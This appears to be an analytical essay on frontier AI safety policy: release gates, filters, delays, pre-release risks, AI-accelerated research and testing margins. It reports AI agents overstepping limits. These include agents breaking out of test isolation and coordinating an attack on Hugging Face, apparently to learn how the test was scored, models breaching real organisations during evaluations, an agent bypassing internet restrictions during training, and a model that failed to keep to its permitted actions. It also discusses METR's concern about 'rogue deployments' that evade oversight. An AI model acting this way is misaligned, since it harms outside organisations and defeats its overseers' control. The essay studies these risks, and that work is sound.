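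Filters work less well when good and bad uses look the same, as they often do in cybersecurity. The developer then has to decide which users may make such requests. With Opus 4, Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain filters after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules in the past. It continues to monitor them and can switch the filters back on.

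Such exemptions have grown into separate versions of a model. OpenAI offers Astra to the public with safeguards that block advanced attack work. It gave a small group of testers fuller access first and planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra earned its Critical rating in tests of the version with fuller access, so the public version does not perform as well at attack. Anthropic gives its versions separate names. It released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public on 9 June 2026, and in November it announced Fable 5.2 together with Mythos 5.2, which it offers only to vetted organisations.

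With two versions of a model, a company can sell most of its abilities without giving everyone the most dangerous ability. This depends on keeping the wrong people out of the restricted version, and access controls can fail early. Freedom Bunker reports that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the first day. Even a vetted customer may have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

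Delay is the most restrictive option, and it has usually not applied to everyone. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026, until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. A small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models in the meantime, which gave defenders a head start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably given up a large part of its several-month lead. OpenAI delayed Astra for less time, and spent much of the delay on the safeguards it needed for release.

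On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was again holding back new models. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026), he says that the company "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it can improve its filters against misuse, but he gives no end date. A separate measure delays the start of pretraining for the next model by six weeks. Johnson's article, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, incorrectly reports this as a delay to the release of the latest model.

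The hold is also narrower than some headlines suggest. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* both say it covers some frontier models, which fits Amodei's remark that the company had pushed back "some model launches". He did not mention withdrawing models already on sale. Anthropic had announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier. A hold on general release also doesn't prevent the company from giving a new model to selected customers, as it did with Mythos Preview. Amodei still opposes halting AI development as a whole, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

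Anthropic imposed the hold because it found that its filters "were not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed. With Opus 4, the company had prepared its protections in advance and could launch on time. In November 2026 the models were ready before the protections were, which is when a capability gate is supposed to stop a release. But the announcement didn't name a capability or a threshold, so nobody outside the company can say how far the filters fell short or when they will be good enough.

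### When nobody can rule the danger out

A developer that restricts a model because it "cannot rule out" an ability puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe. Anthropic says its policy requires the stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave the same reasoning in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said he wasn't certain that Opus 4 posed a severe risk, but that the company hadn't ruled it out.

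The usual alternative is to restrict a model only after someone proves that it is dangerous. This would be a poor rule for biological weapons, because the clearest proof would be an attack. Even indirect tests take longer as models get closer to the threshold, and Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model. Under a rule that required proof, the public would have had Opus 4 without the filters while the evaluation continued.

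A more burdensome restriction requires a higher probability that the model has the ability. Let p be that probability, H the harm the restriction would prevent if the model has the ability, and L the loss the restriction causes. The restriction is worthwhile if pH > L, or p > L/H. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 50. A narrow filter that causes a loss of 1 is worthwhile if p is above 2%. Withholding the model for several months might cause a loss of 20, which would require p to be above 40%.

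The developers have roughly followed this logic. When the evidence that a model had reached a threshold was weak, as with Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic and OpenAI released it with added safeguards. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for months when it believed the model could already find and exploit serious flaws. OpenAI, however, paused some internal work on Astra while still unsure whether the model had reached a threshold, though it had a firm answer within weeks.

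Opus 4's ASL-3 rating was precautionary. It described the protections that Anthropic had switched on and gave little information about the model itself. One commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. For users there was no difference at first, because the filters were the same. But Anthropic could remove the protections from Opus 4 if further tests placed it below the threshold, and it would not have that reason to remove them from a model that had definitely crossed the threshold.

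The rule's effect also depends on how carefully a company tests and how much evidence it demands to rule out a danger. A company that accepts one reassuring result will rarely find a danger it "cannot rule out". If its tests are too easy, every new model will pass, and the company will have to treat harmless models as dangerous. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether the tests behind the Opus 4 decision show that an amateur could develop a biological weapon. A model can earn marks for a written plan that includes the right steps, but someone still has to carry them out in a laboratory, where cells die and samples become contaminated.

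Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this part directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but did not involve a dangerous virus. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Novices with AI did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

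This counts against the idea that models of that period could turn many novices into competent virologists. It also suggests that tests based on written plans may overstate how much models help people in practice. The filters on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent may have protected the public from a danger that was still small.

But the trial does not show that the companies were wrong to say they couldn't rule out the danger. The two percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the ratio between them runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to a fifth or nearly tripling it. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 for written plans lies inside this range, although the two numbers measure different things. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI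 multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is more likely than none, and much of the harm from such weapons could come from one rare success.

The trial also covered only part of the threshold. ASL-3 concerns obtaining and using a weapon as well as making one, and it applies to people with a basic scientific education, who may benefit more from a model's advice than novices do.

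The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. It took place between June and August 2025, with models from the middle of that year. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic already had its Mythos-class models. Later models may give better advice, notice a novice's mistakes from a photograph or plan the work themselves, and people may have become better at using them. A null result for one generation of models is not evidence that the next is harmless. A new trial would take months, so a developer that waited for laboratory evidence before adding safeguards would release several generations of models without them.

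Cybersecurity is easier to test than biology. A model can attack real software on an isolated computer, and testers can see within hours whether the attack works. This helps explain why OpenAI could move from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed rating for Astra in 25 days, while the rating of Opus 4 rested on a proxy. A precaution in cybersecurity can reasonably be brief, but a developer may have to keep a biology precaution in place for as long as it offers the model, because nobody can safely run the decisive test.

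### A release that OpenAI stopped because of behaviour

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do in internal tests.

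Crossing a capability threshold would not by itself have stopped this release. Earlier that month, OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical, the highest level in its framework, after concluding that the safeguards were sufficient. One of its reasons was that the model, which it called "our most aligned model to date", behaved well. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

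Four weeks later, OpenAI was not willing to make the same claim about the successor. Filters and identity checks are only limited help against a model that exceeds its instructions, because it can do so while working for an honest customer. OpenAI would have to change how the model behaves or find a reliable way to stop it while it is exceeding its instructions. Ability still mattered to the decision, since a model that can break into defended systems does more damage when it disobeys. But OpenAI released only one of the two models even though they had the same cyber rating, so the rating alone did not determine the decision.

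## What can go wrong before a model is released?

OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers, but it had already trained the model and run it internally. A gate on release doesn't cover those steps, even if they are dangerous. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this was a serious gap because safety policies and outside testers focused on the period just before launch.

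METR compared this approach with the rules for ordinary products. Companies crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run clinical trials of medical devices, because these products mainly endanger the people who use them. An AI model can harm people who have never used it, even while only its developer has it. METR thought dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology were a better comparison, since society demands strong security from people who work with them long before anyone uses the results.

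### The argument for acting earlier

The argument has five steps:

1. A dangerous ability exists once training has produced it, whether or not the developer releases the model.
2. People and computer systems can reach the model before release.
3. The ability can therefore cause harm before release.
4. A check at release comes too late to prevent that harm.
5. Preventing it therefore requires some restriction at an earlier stage.

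An ability exists once training has produced it, but it may go unused until somebody finds the right instructions or tools. Anyone who holds the weights can keep looking for them, which is why Anthropic's 2023 policy counted abilities that cheap further work could bring out.

The number of people and systems that can reach an unreleased model depends on the company. A developer could keep a finished model on isolated machines and let only a handful of staff use it. But it has good reasons to put its best model to work immediately, and a model that writes a company's software needs access to that software.

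The step to actual harm is currently the weakest. Existence and access make harm possible, but how likely and how bad it would be depends on the safeguards the company already has and on what people and models do with the access. Judging this requires evidence.

A check at release cannot directly prevent harm that happens earlier. A rule on release could still have an indirect effect, since a company that expects to be barred from selling a model has less reason to train it. This deterrent disappears if the model is worth having for internal use alone, for example to speed up the company's own research.

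The conclusion is also modest, because "some restriction" need not mean a halt to training. METR asked companies to test models earlier, at a minimum before widespread internal use. It also asked them to forecast models' abilities, secure the weights, monitor internal use and tell the public more. Its most demanding request was that they avoid developing models their safeguards cannot handle. METR still thought testing before release was likely necessary.

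Training deserves particular attention because it is harder to undo than the steps that follow it. METR's article explains that if a company withdraws a model from its public service, outsiders can no longer misuse it there, and if it stops internal use, it ends the risks of that use. But if it stops training, the weights it has already produced are still on its computers and can be stolen.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

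As the Heron example showed, release filters do nothing against a thief who has copied the weights. METR adds that a company's secret training methods are also worth stealing, because they help a thief build their own model.

The evidence for this route is mostly indirect. Stable Diffusion's weights did leak in 2022, but Stability AI already planned to publish them. The outsiders who reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on its first day could use the model but did not get a copy of it.

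In a share filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the pretraining of a new model "for more than a month" to better protect model weights from theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that no outsider can check either the original date or the new one, but accepts that Anthropic changed its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay suggests that Anthropic did not think its security was good enough for the next model. It doesn't show that anyone had tried to steal the current one, and Amodei said that no specific security incident had led to the decision, according to the broadcaster WPXI.

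Secrecy offers a little protection against theft because, as METR acknowledges, thieves are less likely to go after a model they don't know about. But the leading developers are obvious targets whether or not they have announced a new model.

Employees can misuse a model without stealing it. They may have access to a "helpful-only" version, which the company has trained to carry out requests without the usual refusals. METR worried that someone might use this access for ideological or practical reasons, and it objected more generally to a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems.

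The risk of misuse by employees depends heavily on how many of them have access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 employees can use an unfiltered model and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting serious misuse. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 18%. If only 50 employees have access, it is about 0.5%. Vetting employees and keeping good records of their requests would reduce the chance further.

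METR's article describes no case of an employee misusing a model in this way. The concern is based on employees having access to models without the filters applied at release. This is a reason to limit who can use an unfiltered model and to monitor how they use it, but a weaker reason not to train the model at all.

### Harmful action by the model itself

A model can also cause harm without a thief or a dishonest employee. In 2025 METR warned that a model with unintended goals might sabotage research, copy its weights to computers outside the company or persuade people to help it, perhaps while still in training. The incidents of 2026 were less dramatic, but they included break-ins at outside organisations.

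In July, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of many agents, models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but between the 11th and 13th they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR later investigated, and AFP covered its findings in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

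Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The attack had ended a week earlier, so it was too late for OpenAI to intervene.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some of which dated back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

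On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI afterwards halted work on its most capable models for 11 days. A few questions to a chatbot are a minor matter, but the model was still in training, when its abilities were changing and testers could have had only provisional results.

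None of these incidents involved a customer, so a stricter rule on release would not have prevented them. They are strong evidence that a model can cause harm before release, but much weaker evidence that the harm would be catastrophic.

Testing a model's ability to carry out attacks creates risks before release. Testers can't measure this ability if the model refuses to attack, so they use a version that rarely refuses. They also give it tools and computing time, and may run many copies together. These conditions make the results more informative but also make an accident more serious.

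The testers must also decide how strictly to isolate the model before they know the test result. If they base that decision on the previous model's score, and the new model is much better, the isolation may be too weak for the ability they are testing. It would be safer to assume a large improvement and relax the isolation later.

A model can do damage in a test even when it follows its instructions. If a set-up error directs it at a real organisation's computers instead of the practice target, it will attack them. The organisation suffers a break-in, just as it would if the model had left the practice network on its own initiative. Skipping the test doesn't solve the problem, because the developer would then put the model to work without knowing what it could do.

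### Models at work inside the company

Internal use lasts longer than testing and gives models access to more valuable systems. METR examined internal use in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies gave it confidential information, including how they used the models. METR looked at what the models could do, how well their behaviour matched what people intended and how closely the companies monitored them.

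METR's main concern was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without the people in charge knowing. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one.

METR's colleagues tested the models and also looked directly for weaknesses in the company's defences. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* describes how a security tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil version of Claude and working out how to start a rogue deployment without being caught. But a person is an imperfect stand-in for a model, because an expert may plan better than the model would, while a model can work faster and run many copies of itself.

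Wiblin sets out the case under motive, opportunity and means. An agent could have a motive to take more computing power if that would help with its task, without hating its developer or wanting to be free. Its opportunities include "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking a person to approve each step. Skipping these approvals saves employees a great deal of time but leaves them knowing less about what the agent has done.

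"Plausibly" and "minimal" are important qualifications. Starting a few unauthorised agents is far easier than keeping them running while engineers search for them. METR described what the agents could have done and did not claim to have found a rogue deployment under way.

The Hugging Face attack two months later supports part of the concern. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a channel that the company had not authorised, and they attacked an outside organisation before anyone stopped them. They were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started them and given them a task. But the attack makes it harder to assume that staff will know what their agents are doing just because the agents run on the company's own computers.

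### Faster research that outsiders can't see

The fourth route to harm is less direct. A model that helps to build its successor leaves less time to prepare for what the successor can do. Suppose a company expects to reach a dangerous ability in 12 months and needs 12 months to build the safeguards. If its progress toward the ability doubles in pace, it will have the ability six months before the safeguards are ready. Outsiders may not notice until the company releases something.

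The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access to their models.

METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Considering other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised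 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

This estimate covers tasks where it is clear whether an answer is right. Models may be improving more slowly at messier work, such as deciding which research question is worth pursuing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies.

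A faster pace of AI progress can have causes other than AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That explains the earlier acceleration across the industry better than it explains METR's result, because reasoning models had already appeared in 2024, within METR's period of comparison. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed heavily in late 2025. By October 2026, it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica.

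Employees report far larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says, citing METR, that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This estimate, based on interviews and informal polls, was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers were delivering eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

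These numbers can be compatible with research that is only twice as fast. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and the rest takes as long as before, the whole takes about half the time. The rest might include waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. The employees may also be wrong about their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey at Anthropic, citing the small sample, the way the company framed its questions and past research on how poorly people judge such effects. It judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusions about the risk from automated research.

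### Did AI double the pace?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its public report of August 2026, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, it still had found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR's estimate of 5 November seemed to contradict these findings because METR and Anthropic were measuring different things.

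| Date in 2026 | Estimate by | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public report | AI's effect on its research | Below 2 |
| August | Anthropic, private report | AI's effect on its research | Just below 2, possibly above |
| September | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5.5 | AI's effect on its research | At least 1.5 |
| 5 November | METR | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, from any cause | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
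| 10 November | Anthropic, share filing | AI's effect, judged partly on expected models | Threshold of 2 met |

METR's estimated speed-up of 1.9 times includes every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic's threshold counts only the part due to AI. Roughly, if AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, it adds about 0.72. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below Anthropic's threshold. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's interval. The threshold lies well within that range, so we can't tell from the data whether it has been met.

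Researchers already had some help from AI during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so the comparison leaves out whatever speed-up they had gained by then. The effect would be larger if measured against research without any AI.

The difference in definitions doesn't fully excuse Anthropic's public statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two.

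METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

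Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a share filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Whether the August figure was just above or just below two no longer matters much for Anthropic's policy.

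Outsiders could hardly have worked this out themselves. Anthropic had completed three training runs between July and October, and METR's report referred to the resulting unreleased models only as Models 2, 3 and 4. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone could support the argument that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that argument no longer held. A check at release would have missed the models that were speeding up research the most.

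Outsiders still can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and could give other developers "a road map" for going faster. The concern about helping others go faster is reasonable if one thinks the pace is already dangerous, but withholding the evidence leaves the public dependent on one team that Anthropic invited in.

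The trend also might not continue. METR saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would clearly hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident that it had found them all. So far, AI has also helped mostly as an assistant. According to METR, the models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on their own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that they might soon.

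### Better security or limits on capability?

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that the 2026 incidents were failures of isolation. Anthropic had configured its tests badly, and OpenAI's agents reached networks they should not have been able to reach. Properly isolated machines would have prevented the break-ins without making any model less capable. The reported damage was also small compared with the catastrophes that safety policies are meant to prevent. On this view, developers need better engineers and more careful checks, which would be a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a model.

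The objection is right about the immediate cause, but a hole in the isolation does little harm if the model can't find it. Isolation that was good enough for last year's model may therefore be far too weak for a more capable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of test environments have a hole and that a weak model exploits 1% of those holes. It will cause about one breach in 10,000 runs. A stronger model that exploits half of the holes will cause about 50. To get back to one breach, the developer would have to reduce the share of environments with a hole from 1% to 0.02%.

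This is an argument for capability gates, which make security requirements depend on capability. One such gate is a rule that a model above a certain cyber threshold may be tested only on machines that meet a stricter standard. This rule limits capability and improves security at the same time. The sceptic's objection is much stronger against a halt to training that does not end once a security standard is met.

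Developers may also be unable to fix their isolation quickly. OpenAI tightened its security in August after the Hugging Face attack in July, but a model in training still got onto the internet in September. A company should have to show that its isolation works against a model of the relevant ability, because a promise to repair the last fault is weak evidence that there won't be another.

If METR is right about what the agents were trying to do at Hugging Face, the agents had no reason to cause more harm than they did, so the limited damage is weak evidence of how much they could have caused. METR's finding also counts against the most alarming interpretation, that hundreds of agents were trying to escape from their developer.

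Isolation is less useful once a developer starts using a model internally. A model on a sealed machine can't edit the company's code or run its experiments, so the developer has to give up some isolation to use it for this work. Even a perfectly secured model can still speed up research.

To prevent theft, a developer needs security strong enough to stop whoever is likely to try to steal the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed only to make theft by a state expensive, because stopping a determined state entirely is much harder. If a model would be catastrophic in a state's possession and the developer can't prevent the theft, filters and careful testing won't help. The only reliable protection is not to train the model until the necessary security is in place.

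## Can a developer tell in advance that a model will cross a threshold?

A developer that wants its security in place before it trains a dangerous model needs to know in advance that the model will be dangerous. It can usually predict that its next model will be better at the things it already measures, but it is much harder to predict that the model will be able to break into a well-defended browser or guide someone through making a weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of industry practice, the science of capability prediction is still "nascent". Developers therefore look for early signs of dangerous capabilities and try to leave a safety margin for any they miss.

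### Forecasts, snapshots and proxy tests

Before a training run begins, a developer can forecast the model's scores by training a series of smaller models, measuring how their scores change with the amount of computation, and extending the curve to the size of the planned run. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced, calls for using such curves, known as scaling laws, to estimate how much computation would take a model over each threshold. Anthropic promised in 2023 to forecast each model's capabilities before training it, including the likelihood that it would reach the next safety level. These forecasts were meant only to inform people such as executives and the board, and did not commit the company to anything.

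Scaling laws work best for what training directly improves, which at first is text prediction. Success on long tasks is harder to predict. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about 1% of the time. That rises to about 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. A developer that scored only complete successes would see almost none and then a sudden jump, even though the model had been improving steadily. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers give partial credit or test the steps separately. This gives earlier warning if they know what the steps are.

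Once training has begun, the developer can test a snapshot, a copy of the partly trained model. This gives evidence about the model itself, whereas a forecast relies on smaller related models. But a snapshot has not been through the later stages of training, so it may do badly at tasks the finished model will manage. Anthropic planned to give snapshots some additional training before testing them, and warned that performance might not rise evenly with computation in the middle of a run. The Frontier Model Forum describes attempts to test a late snapshot thoroughly and then check automatically that the final version has not changed too much, but it does not yet consider these techniques reliable.

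Developers can also use a proxy test, which is easier than the dangerous task. METR recommends choosing a task that a model with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do. If the model fails even after a serious effort to make it succeed, it probably lacks the ability. One of METR's examples is BioLP-Bench, a test on biology lab protocols. Experts scored 38.4% on average, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and the older GPT-4o scored 20%. METR suggests setting the limit well below the scores of experts and reference models. A model that exceeds the limit has to take slower, more realistic tests.

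Anthropic's 2023 test for autonomous replication used lenient scoring for the same purpose. The tasks would have taken an expert about two to eight hours, and a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably reach a much higher one with a little more work.

A proxy test can mislead if the developer picks the wrong task. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of testing whether a model can invent new biological threats. A model may be bad at this and still help someone with other parts of making a weapon.

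The warnings developers have disclosed were of limited use for deciding what to train. Because scores on hacking exercises were rising, OpenAI planned as though every new model might reach its High level. This was a sensible precaution, but it did not single out any model. OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra was more specific. It came from testing Astra itself, so it could help the company prepare for release but came too late for deciding whether to start training.

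### How often to test

A developer that tests during training has to decide how far the model may advance between tests. The early policies measured this in effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in method. If a new method achieves the same result with half the computation, a run that uses it with as much computation as before has twice the effective compute.

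| Policy | When the developer tests or reports |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Tests at every doubling of effective compute during training |
| METR's template | Tests after a fourfold increase, and at least every six months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests after a fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements made after training |
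| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Safety review before each new stage; tests of monitorability during training and before deployment |

Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's early rule in his commentary on its first framework. OpenAI now ties its reviews to the stages of development.

Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. The 2026 policy schedules reports instead of tests, and the company may test more often than it reports. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed publicly.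 This applies only to risks from automated research or from a misaligned model in a sensitive role. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, so a slow assessment delays the analysis.

When progress speeds up, models improve more between tests held a fixed number of months apart. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, the company uses three times as much computation in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase. Over six months, effective compute would then grow ninefold instead of threefold, more than twice the fourfold increase that used to trigger testing. Tests scheduled by effective compute would automatically become more frequent.

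### How large the margin has to be

A developer tests a model only at intervals, so the developer may discover a dangerous ability late. To allow for this, the developer can set a warning threshold below the level at which danger begins. When a model reaches that threshold, the developer pauses or adds safeguards.

Let C be the effective compute at which danger begins, and let A be the level that triggers the alarm. The developer tests the model each time its effective compute has grown by a factor of s. In the worst case, the model is just below A at one test, so training continues and the next test comes when the model is just below s·A. Training also continues during that test, and effective compute grows by a further factor of d before the results arrive, which brings the model to nearly s·d·A. People later discover better instructions, tools or fine-tuning that improve the model as much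 as multiplying its effective compute by e.

For the model to remain at or below the danger level even then, s·d·e·A must not exceed C. The alarm must therefore be at or below

**C / (s · d · e)**

If s = 4, d = 1.25 and e = 3, the alarm must be at one-fifteenth of the danger level. If danger begins at 150 units of effective compute, the alarm has to be at 10. A model could pass a test at just under 10, take its next one at just under 40, reach 50 before the results arrive, and perform like a model at 150 once people have learned to get the most out of it. If the developer tests at every doubling instead, s = 2 and the alarm can be at 20. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has established the right values for a real model.

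The delay matters most early in a run. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that tests near a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results raise questions. If training continues at a constant rate, a two-week wait after 56 days increases the computation by a quarter (d = 1.25), while the same wait after 14 days doubles it. A developer can keep d at 1 by pausing training until the results arrive, but its chips then sit idle or must be used for other work.

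In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a margin of 6 with a testing interval of 4. This left a factor of 1.5 for everything else, so if d was 1.25, later elicitation could contribute a factor of at most 1.2. To cover part of this problem, the company planned to test with nearly the best elicitation it had and to count abilities that a little further work could bring out. It also suggested that more dangerous levels might require tests at every doubling or a larger margin.

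To use the formula, a developer has to know C, which is the hardest part of the problem. If the estimate of C might be three times too high, a cautious developer has to divide by another factor of three. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin of 6 in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. But a developer that can't estimate the size of its error still needs a margin, and has more reason to be cautious. Without a stated number, outsiders can't tell how cautious it is.

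### Progress that happens after pretraining

Effective compute was a reasonable guide when most of a model's abilities came from pretraining. Anthropic planned to track it partly by measuring how well a model predicted text it had not seen. But reinforcement learning can then make the model much better at programming or hacking while hardly changing how well the underlying model predicts text. A developer who relies on that measure to schedule tests might not run a new one, which is one reason to also test every few months.

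A further difficulty is that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer, without any change to its weights. A user who lets it think for hours may get a working attack that it could not have produced in a minute. The developer has to decide how much computing time to allow in a test, and real attackers might use more. Anthropic's 2023 test allowed about $1,000 per attempt, roughly the cost of an expert's working day.

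Both developments increase e in the formula. If reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together were worth a factor of 10, with the other numbers as before, the alarm would have to be 50 times below the danger level. An alarm set that low might stop models that nobody has reason to fear. A developer could reduce the problem by giving its snapshots some reinforcement learning and plenty of thinking time before testing them, so that e includes only improvements discovered later. This would make every test slower and more expensive.

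### A limit based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. He suggested that no company should cross the first limit until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete standard. One possible standard is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

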